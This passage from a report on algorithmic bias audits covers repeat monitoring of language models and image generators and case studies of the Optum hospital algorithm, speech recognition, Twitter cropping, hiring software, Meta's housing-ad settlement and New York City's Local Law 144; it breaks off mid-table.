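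Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had announced. The system also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 started refusing many more texts related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion. The researchers suggest these changes may be linked to political events at the time, but they could not establish the cause.

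Even in regular monitoring, a change in method can look like a change in the model. From 15 August 2025, Dai and colleagues shortened texts that GPT models had refused as too long and resubmitted them. This would tend to lower the refusal rate, so it can't explain the increases. The system also detects refusals partly by searching for phrases that the researchers collected in each model's first round. If a model later refused in different words, its refusal rate could appear to fall.

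The study provides evidence that model behaviour can change between audits without public notice. However, it measured refusals and did not compare how the models treated different groups of people. It also had no comparison that could show whether public monitoring influenced the companies.

A one-off audit can't detect later changes to a system. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested image generators from Google and OpenAI in January 2026, using four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to produce 3,200 images. Software classified more than 96% of the people in them as white. It classified 94% of the people in Google's images as women and 71% of those in OpenAI's as men.

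Without an earlier or later round, nobody can tell whether these defaults were getting stronger or weaker. A second auditor would also have to copy the first one's prompts carefully, because the wording strongly affected the results. OpenAI's model produced men 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 28% of the time for "someone". An auditor who switched from one prompt to the other could report a reversal even if the model had not changed.

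The measuring tool would also have to stay the same. Balestri classified gender and race with Deepface, the free program that had misclassified most of the women from the Global South in the cricket study. If a second auditor used a more accurate classifier, the measured share of women could rise even if the audited system had not changed.

### When to repeat an audit

Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. A yearly schedule can be too slow. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, but an audit of Gemini 2.0 Flash from September 2025 would have described a model that Google shut down eight and a half months later.

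A change of model can't be the only trigger, because providers don't announce every change. Facchini reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect a model's answers. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google listed this in its public changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have known.

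An employer that relies on a commercial language model should therefore run a full audit before it switches to a new model, and start preparing that audit when the provider announces that the current model will be retired. Between full audits, it should run a smaller version of the same test at regular intervals, perhaps every month. If the result moves well outside its usual range, the employer should repeat the full audit.

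The smaller test will miss some changes. With 5,400 calls per round, Facchini could reliably detect a change of about 0.10 standard deviations in GPT-4.1's university preference, before allowing for the small number of names. Precision depends on the square root of the number of calls, so a test with a quarter as many calls could reliably detect only changes of about 0.20 or more. It would probably have missed GPT-4.1's fall from 0.47 to 0.37 but caught the rise from 0.24 to 0.77 between DeepSeek's two models.

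The employer should run the small test several times before relying on it, to learn the usual range. It should also save the exact prompts and the model name that the provider reports with each answer. Facchini could rule out a change in wording as the cause of GPT-4.1's new results because the saved prompts from both years were identical.

Face recognition needs a different testing schedule. Owners usually know when a new version of their algorithm is coming and can test it before installing it. An unchanged algorithm still needs occasional checks, because its errors depend on the photographs. NIST notes that poor lighting can make software miss more matches for people with dark skin, and that a badly adjusted camera can do the same for very tall or short people. A new camera could therefore create a gap between groups even if the software stays the same. Grother and colleagues advise owners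 to measure accuracy on their own images for reasons like this.

Owners also have to replace old algorithms before people can benefit from better ones. An audit of an unchanged algorithm may stay accurate for years, but only because the errors it found remain. Grother recommends contracts that allow regular upgrades, and each upgrade would need its own test.

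## What organisations changed without a legal order: health care, speech, image cropping and hiring software

The companies audited in Gender Shades updated their products without an order from a court or regulator. Several other well-known cases help show how typical that was. Outside researchers found racial bias in a hospital algorithm and in speech recognition, Twitter studied its own photo cropping after users complained, and two sellers of hiring software paid outsiders to audit them. Twitter's is the only case where anyone could easily confirm that the company had removed the fault.

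### A hospital algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products without naming it. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its Optum division.

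The researchers had far better access than most outside auditors. They obtained records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients through a large academic hospital. The records included the algorithm's scores, the data used to produce them and the patients' later health. The researchers took no money from the manufacturer and contacted it only after finishing their analysis.

At this hospital, a score in the top 3% automatically marked a patient for the programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

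The developer had trained the algorithm, which did not use race, to predict the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

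Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one can't take time off work to see a doctor, so that patient's care costs $8,000 a year while the other's costs $10,000. An accurate cost predictor will rank the patient who costs less below the other. With the real algorithm, Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with the patients' health.

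The study's best-known result, from a simulation, is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. It used records of how ill people turned out to be that year, which an algorithm would not have when making its prediction, so a real replacement algorithm would probably change the selection less.

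The researchers also trained three models of their own, which differed only in what they predicted. The table shows which patients each model placed in its highest-scoring 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all patients' active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
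| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected, but it made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients. A hospital that buys the software mainly to control spending might not want that change.

Doctors could decide whether to enrol patients with scores below the automatic cutoff, but they did little to correct the bias. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

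### A promising experiment, but no known fix

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the prediction target to a combination of health and cost, keeping the same data and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

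The 84% figure comes from an experiment, not from the product hospitals were using. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they would keep working with the company without pay and hoped to include the improvements in a future version.

The company sounded less self-critical in public. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that Optum was working with the researchers on a correction. But UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true but didn't answer the objection that hospitals were using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

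No one ordered the company to change the algorithm, but it was under official pressure. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Two senators also sent letters to federal agencies and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (*Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). Any change at Optum could therefore have been a response to the evidence, the publicity or the fear of regulation.

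It is unclear whether Optum ever put the correction into the product. Obermeyer said in written testimony to the US Senate that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today" (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024), but he did not say whether Impact Pro was one of them. There appears to be no published outside test of a corrected version.

The study did prompt at least one other vendor to check its products. Milliman (2020) tested its risk models using the study's definition of racial bias and reported finding none, though this is the company's own account. If other vendors also checked their models, some may have fixed faults without announcing it. But Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that they had found biased algorithms throughout the health care system while working with dozens of organisations, so the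 problem clearly extended beyond Optum.

Organisations can also respond to criticism with a bad fix. Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula, and older versions gave Black patients a higher estimate than otherwise similar white patients. Critics objected that this made Black patients look healthier than they were. Without a legal order, many hospitals began using the white patients' formula for everyone. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) argues that the new estimates typically made Black patients look sicker than they were and may have led to wrong diagnoses. Researchers later developed a formula that replaced race with a second blood measurement and was about equally accurate for both groups.

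### Speech recognition from five companies

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. They then compared each product's transcript with a human one:

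word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the human transcript

The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is unusable, the software produced unusable transcripts for 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of white speakers' clips.

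The Black speakers came from the eastern United States and the white speakers from California, so regional accents could explain some of the gap. But the products made more errors on speakers who used more features of African American English. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest such features, and their error rate was close to the rates for white Californians.

To find the cause, the researchers compared Black and white speakers saying exactly the same short phrases.

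| Company | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The words were identical, so differences in grammar or vocabulary can't explain these gaps. The researchers concluded that the software had trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm, probably because the companies had trained it on too few recordings of them. This suggested adding more such recordings, but collecting and transcribing many hours of speech costs far more than changing the target of an existing hospital algorithm.

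Google, one of the audited companies, later helped to collect such recordings. In 2025 Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, released about 600 hours of African American English. The audit had called for this kind of data, but the release doesn't show that the audit led to the project or that Google's products improved.

Koenecke and colleagues published their data and code, so other researchers can test newer products on the same clips. Companies can also train their products on those clips, so a better score might partly reflect overfitting to the audit.

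Later tests suggest progress but don't show whether the racial gap has closed. When OpenAI introduced its Whisper speech recogniser in 2022, it reported a word error rate of about 16% on interviews from the same collection of Black speakers, well below Microsoft's 27%. But OpenAI was not one of the five audited companies, and it used a different selection of clips. It also gave no figure for a matched group of white speakers. If their error rate were 8%, Black speakers would still face twice as many errors.

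Newer software can also make errors that a word error rate hardly reflects. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and other researchers tested Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these invented passages were harmful, for example because they added violence. The problem was more common in recordings with long pauses, which people with aphasia tend to make. A company could therefore have reduced its average error rate for every racial group while creating a new problem for people with a disability.

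### Twitter's photo previews

Twitter used an algorithm to crop large photographs for previews. In September 2020, users posted pictures containing a Black face and a white face and found that the preview often showed only the white one. Twitter replied that it had tested the algorithm before launch and found no racial or gender bias, but promised to investigate further.

Three Twitter researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, published the results in May 2021. They joined photographs of people from different groups and recorded whom the algorithm kept in the preview. The algorithm scored each part of a picture by how likely it was to attract the eye, then centred the preview on the highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in scores could decide who was cropped out. Twitter reported an 8% difference from equal treatment in favour of women over men, and 4% in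 favour of white people over Black people.

The researchers recommended letting users choose how their pictures appeared instead of trying to make the algorithm fairer. Twitter had already said in October 2020 that it would rely less on automatic cropping, and it started showing most single photographs in full on its phone app shortly before the study came out. Users' complaints were probably the main cause of the change, because Twitter announced its plan within weeks of them.

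That August, Twitter released the cropping code and offered prizes to outsiders who found further harms. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the top prize of $3,500 by altering computer-generated faces and measuring how the algorithm's scores changed. Slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces tended to score higher. Another entrant found that the algorithm favoured text in Latin script over Arabic. Twitter's own study had not covered these faults, which supports the case for inviting outsiders even after a careful internal review. But the contest could add little improvement, because the company had already stopped most automatic cropping.

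Twitter could also give up its cropping feature easily, because it was a minor convenience and removing it didn't require collecting data or persuading customers to install anything. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues list Twitter among companies that critics have accused of drawing attention to fairness and away from harder problems, such as privacy and misinformation. Twitter's new research practice didn't last either. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, it laid off most of the team that had run the contest.

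### Hiring software that passed its audits

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews. Until 2020, some of its scores drew on applicants' facial movements as well as their words. In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate this practice.

HireVue then commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit one use of its software, ready-made assessments for hiring people early in their careers. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. In the same announcement, it disclosed that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. Readers could easily have inferred that the auditors had approved all of HireVue's technology, or that the audit had led the company to drop facial analysis.

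HireVue gave a different reason for dropping facial analysis, saying that its analysis of applicants' words had improved so much that facial data added little. That would have made facial analysis easy to give up, particularly while campaigners were attacking it. Applicants can't see how the software calculates their scores, so the public has only the company's word for the change. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of this audit as evidence that a company that controls publication can distort even a hired consultant's work.

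The pymetrics audit was more open. The company sold online games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks, and compared applicants' results with those of a client's successful employees. Before a client used a model, pymetrics checked that its selection rates satisfied the four-fifths rule. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the source code to find out whether the company did this, and concluded in a 2021 paper that it did.

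This is useful evidence about the company's practice, and outsiders could rarely have obtained it without the company's cooperation. But the audit did not test whether the games identified people who would do the job well. Software that chose applicants at random would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule in a large enough sample, even though it would be useless for hiring. The rule also does not cover groups outside the comparison, such as people with disabilities who might find a timed game difficult.

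Other researchers objected to the payment and to the employees' role in writing the paper. Both are reasons for caution, but they don't make the result false. A more basic limitation is that the audit checked a safeguard pymetrics already had, so a pass could reassure clients but gave the company little to fix. Neither hiring audit included a repeat round that could show an improvement.

### Why the outcomes differed

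| Case | Auditors' access | Company's cooperation | Cost of the fix | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm | Scores, input data and health records, from a hospital | Substantial, after the analysis | Moderate, with a possible loss of accuracy on costs | High, with letters from regulators and senators |
| Speech recognition | Transcripts only | Not essential to the test | High, because companies needed new recordings | High |
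| Twitter cropping | Full for staff, and the released code for outsiders | The company ran the study | Low | Very high, because users could repeat the test |
| HireVue | What the company agreed to provide | The company commissioned the audit | Low for dropping facial analysis | Mostly through the company's announcement |
| pymetrics | Source code | The company paid for and co-wrote the study | None, because it passed | Moderate, partly because of the dispute over independence |

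Good access helped auditors explain a fault, but it did not ensure that anyone fixed it. The researchers who studied the hospital algorithm found the cause of its bias and a promising correction, yet the public still can't tell whether patients benefited. Twitter's users had no special access, but they could show the problem in a single picture and see when the company stopped cropping.

Cooperative audits have a similar limitation. Optum could run the hospital study's analysis on millions of patients, and pymetrics could open its code, so both audits produced evidence that an uninvited tester would have struggled to get. But once the joint work ended, outsiders again had to rely on each company's description of its product. A cooperating company could also agree to let the auditor test the next released version and publish the result.

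Some problems were harder to fix than others, which may explain much of the difference between cases. Twitter and HireVue dropped features they could do without, but speech recognition companies could hardly withdraw their main product, and improving it required new data. The cases also differ in several other ways, and none includes a comparison with similar companies that weren't scrutinised, so we can't tell from them how much publicity, cooperation or the difficulty of the fix mattered.

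Outsiders documented the original faults in the hospital algorithm and speech recognition, and they could see that Twitter now showed whole photographs. Northeastern's researchers confirmed how pymetrics tested its models, though the company paid for the work and took part in it. The evidence for HireVue's removal of facial analysis and Milliman's clean result comes from the companies' own reports. The evidence for the 84% reduction at Optum is partly independent, because independent researchers took part in the experiment but the company held the data.

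### The audits nobody hears about

These cases are well known partly because the organisations changed something afterwards. An audit that an organisation ignores makes a less interesting story, and the auditor may never return to check whether the fault is still there. Looking only at famous audits therefore makes auditing seem more effective than it usually is.

Suppose auditors find faults in 100 products, and companies fix 20 of those products. If researchers and journalists write about 16 of the 20 successes but only 8 of the 80 failures, two-thirds of the 24 published cases will be successes, although the true success rate is one in five.

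Raji and colleagues call the impact of outside oversight "undeniable" and cite moratoriums, lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned algorithms. These examples show that audits can have large effects, but not how often, because the list leaves out the audits that companies ignored.

Companies add to the problem when they choose which results to release. A company that commissions audits of three products could publish the one favourable report and keep the other two private. The published report might be accurate, but buyers would get a misleading picture of the company's products.

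Selection can also make audits look less effective than they are. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, because an announcement could attract lawsuits. Unless someone repeats the test, it is hard to tell whether the company fixed anything.

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with unpublished drug trials and created public registers where scientists record each trial before they know its result. Auditors could do the same, listing the product, the test and a date for repeating it before they contact the company. After a few years, anyone could count how many registered audits led to a measured improvement, including those that never made the news.

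## What legal force adds: Meta's advertising and New York City's hiring tools

A law can require a company to bring a measured gap below a set level, or only to measure the gap and publish the result. American authorities have tried both. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a lawsuit by the US Justice Department and agreed to numerical limits on how far the audience for a housing ad could differ from the audience the advertiser had chosen. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, but employers can keep using a tool that does badly in its audit.

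### Who sees a housing ad

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and Meta's software then decides which of those people see it. Bias can enter at either step. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that, at the first step, Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans.

The second step, called ad delivery, can favour some groups even when the advertiser treats everyone alike. The software predicts who is likely to click, so if more women than men have clicked on similar ads, it may show a new one mostly to women. Meta accepts that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or ZIP code.

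Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested delivery separately in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They ran pairs of ads with the same targeting and compared who saw them, so the advertiser's choices could not explain a difference. Housing and job ads still reached audiences skewed by race and gender. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues credit the 2019 study with the first paired-ad method to separate the platform's role from the advertiser's.

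By then the government already had a case open. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) says the federal housing department filed a complaint about both targeting and delivery in August 2018 and formally charged the company in March 2019. More than three years of talks followed. In June 2022 the Justice Department filed its lawsuit and the settlement on the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case.

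### How the Variance Reduction System works

Most importantly, the settlement required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares two audiences for each housing ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who saw that ad. Meta counts impressions (each time an ad appears on someone's screen) and gives more weight to eligible users who see more ads.

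The difference between the two audiences is the ad's variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of eligible impressions − group's share of the ad's impressions|

Suppose men and women each account for 50% of eligible impressions, but women receive 60% of the ad's impressions and men 40%. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. Moving 10% of the ad's impressions from women to men would remove the difference.

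Meta makes a separate calculation for race, with four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other). It takes users' gender from their profiles but has no record of their race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

If the variance is too high, the system changes how hard the ad competes for particular users. Whenever a space opens on someone's screen, Meta holds an instant auction among the ads that could fill it:

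total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.10. Its total value is 0.30 (10 × 0.02 + 0.10), so it loses to a shoe ad worth 0.34. If the housing ad has reached too few men and the user is probably a man, the system might raise the bid to 13. The total becomes 0.36 and the housing ad wins. The system can also lower bids for people in a group that has already seen the ad too often, and advertisers don't see any of these adjustments.

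### The targets, and who checks them

The Justice Department and Meta agreed on the targets in January 2023. The targets set the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within 5% and within 10%, rather than limiting the variance of every ad. The table compares the targets with Meta's results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Housing ads | Variance measured by | Limit | Share of ads required within limit | Share achieved |
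|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
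| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat all eight targets. But the settlement still allowed some disparity, and for about one in six ads in the larger group, the racial makeup of the people who saw the ad differed by more than 10% from that of the eligible audience.

Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, with the government's consent. This arrangement is a weakness, because auditors in the Gujarat pollution trial reported more honestly when the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them. As safeguards, the settlement required a reviewer that had not worked for either side on the case, and it lets a judge settle disputes over what information Meta must provide. If Meta missed the targets in two consecutive four-month periods, the government could also begin a dispute procedure that might end in court.

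Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but is little evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse also ran the measuring process on invented data and looked for problems in the real totals. It found, for example, that the results depended on how certain an estimate of someone's race had to be before Meta used it, and that Meta left out some impressions because it did not know the user's sex or location. It concluded that none of the problems changed the verdict.

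### An outside test with the system on and off

The compliance figures include no housing ads delivered without the system, so they don't show how much difference it made. Meta's engineers made that comparison privately. Their paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that variance fell in simulations and in live tests.

Imana and colleagues found a way to test the system from outside Meta. Advertisers must declare housing ads, and the declaration switches the system on. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so the researchers ran other kinds of ads in pairs of identical copies and declared only one copy in each pair as housing. They used six ads, including one for a hair product, one for golf and two for universities. They targeted three audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records,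 with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20. Separate tests for race and gender brought the total to 36 pairs.

Without the system, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was less to fix.

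These numbers make the system look somewhat more effective than it is. Outsiders can't see the eligible audience that Meta uses as its baseline, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the raw figures also show a large change. Black users made up about 60 to 65% of the hair product ad's audience without the system and 43 to 44% with it, close to the estimated baseline of 42%.

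However, with the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw the ad less. Researchers call it levelling down when a gap narrows without anyone gaining.

The loss was probably avoidable. The researchers also split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of tests, the split campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, for less money per person. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach, so Meta would have to split the campaigns for them.

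### The same system without a binding target

The settlement covers only housing ads. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) promised to extend the system to job and credit ads that year. No outside reviewer had to check the results for those ads, so they provide a useful comparison with housing ads.

Imana and colleagues reran the hair product ad, this time declaring it as a job ad or a credit ad. Black users made up 55 to 60% of the audience, slightly closer to the baseline than when the system was off. The variance was still above 10%, which is outside the main limit for housing ads.

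| How the researchers declared the same ad | Black share of audience | Approximate variance from the 42% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary ad, with the system off | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| As a job or credit ad, with the system on voluntarily | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| As a housing ad, with the system legally required | 43–44% | 1–2% |

This is some of the best available evidence on what legal force adds, because the company, the ad and the method stayed the same. However, it comes from one ad shown to three audiences, and Meta may have had technical reasons for treating the categories differently. Still, we would expect this pattern if Meta had tuned the system to meet the legal target and set a looser standard elsewhere.

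### Meeting the target without helping people

The exact wording of a target also matters once the target is binding. Compliance with the settlement is measured in impressions, so a company could satisfy it by showing an ad for a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance by gender would be zero, although 100 men and one woman had seen the ad.

Every ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether 1,000 people see it or a million, so Meta could meet the targets while exempting its largest ads. Imana and colleagues illustrated this risk with about 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes data on their size. For race, the settlement lets 19% of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions exceed the 10% limit. If the exempt ads were the largest 19% of the political ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen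 at random. The researchers recommend that the reviewer compare the size of the ads that meet the limits with the size of those that don't, though they don't accuse Meta of exempting its largest advertisers.

Nobody has measured whether the system helped anyone find a home. Showing ads to a fairer audience might lead to more viewings and tenancies among people who would otherwise have missed them, but neither the reviewer nor the outside researchers tracked those outcomes.

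### The audits' contribution and the lawsuit's

The 2019 audit can't have started the government's case, because the housing department had complained about ad delivery the year before. ProPublica's earlier reporting may have helped prompt that complaint. Ali and colleagues added a way to show that the platform's own software skewed the audience, which made it harder to blame advertisers. In *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), Meta includes outside researchers' concerns about delivery in its account of how the system came about.

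Evidence and publicity had not solved the problem, however. According to ProPublica, problems with the delivery of housing, job and credit ads persisted for years while Facebook pledged to fix them. A 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and others did not solve the problem either. It restricted the information Facebook could use in a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, but set no limit on demographic skew in the results. When Sapiezynski and other researchers tested the modified tool, they still found demographic bias.

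The 2022 settlement set such a limit, along with a deadline and regular checks. The auditors probably did much of the work of explaining the fault, and the legal case was probably much of the reason Meta had to meet a numerical limit. Meta went further than the law required by withdrawing the modified audience tool for job and credit ads as well as housing ads, as announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment and credit advertisers* (2022). But a 2024 study by Imana and colleagues found skewed delivery of education ads, which the settlement did not cover.

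The legal duty was also temporary, and was due to end on 27 June 2026. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, updated in November 2025, lists no request to extend it or end it early. Unless the parties later agreed on an extension, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the government's promise not to sue over these practices lasted only as long as the settlement. But if Meta relaxed the system or switched it off, advertisers and users probably wouldn't notice unless someone repeated the outside test.

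### New York City's duty to publish

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The law places no duties on the vendors that build the tools.

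The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not require an audit by age or disability, and it sets no passing score. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) explains that an employer whose tool has a very low impact ratio has met its obligations under this law once it publishes the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

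| | Meta's settlement | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | One company | Employers in the city that use a covered tool |
| Required result | Eight numerical targets | None |
| Who does the checking | A firm that Meta proposes and pays, with government consent | An auditor that the employer or vendor hires |
| How often | Every four months | Every year |
| Consequence of a poor result | Explanation and repair, then possibly court | None under this law |
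| Consequence of not reporting | Possible court action | Fines of $500 to $1,500 a day |

The city relied on publicity to improve the tools. Applicants would learn which employers used biased software, and those employers would press their vendors to improve it or switch to another vendor. Raji and Buolamwini expected naming companies to create similar pressure, but their audit tested several rivals in the same way and published the scores together. Under Local Law 144, each employer posts its own audit, in its own format, somewhere on its website.

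### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents for *Auditing the Audits*. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms, although more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because not all of that software ranks or selects people.

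The absence of a published audit does not prove that a company broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially" assists a decision. Suppose two employers buy the same ranking software. One interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores and publishes an audit. The other says that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, and publishes nothing. An outsider can't tell whether the second employer is complying with the law or ignoring it.

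Lucas Wright and co-authors call this "null compliance" in a 2024 study of the same name. They found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, often in obscure parts of employers' websites.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023, and their findings point to the same weakness. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Not every auditor with published work agreed to an interview. The law was also only months old, so practice may have improved since, but experience alone won't remove the exemption because it comes from the law's wording.

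When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action by the city department responsible for the law.

### What the published ratios leave out

In the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold below which US enforcement agencies have traditionally suspected discrimination. In a smaller collection of audits, Wright and co-authors found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 56%.

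A good impact ratio can also be misleading, because the median score is rarely the cutoff for an interview. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top ten applicants, and eight of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 2% divided by 8%, or 0.25.

Some audits had little connection to the employer that published them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the audit. Several companies that used HireVue's software, including JetBlue and Pfizer, published reports with results so similar that they probably came from the same analysis. The law also lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data. About 16% of the reports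 used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random.

Missing information about applicants' sex or race is more widespread, occurring in 83% of the audits. Many applicants decline to state one or the other, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. In several audits, the people left out far outnumbered those included.

Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, and another 200 applicants do not state their sex. The published impact ratio for women is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.90. The table shows how including those 200 applicants could change this ratio.

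| Who the other 200 applicants were | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, and left out | 450 of 1,000 = 45.0% | 500 of 1,000 = 50.0% | 0.90 |
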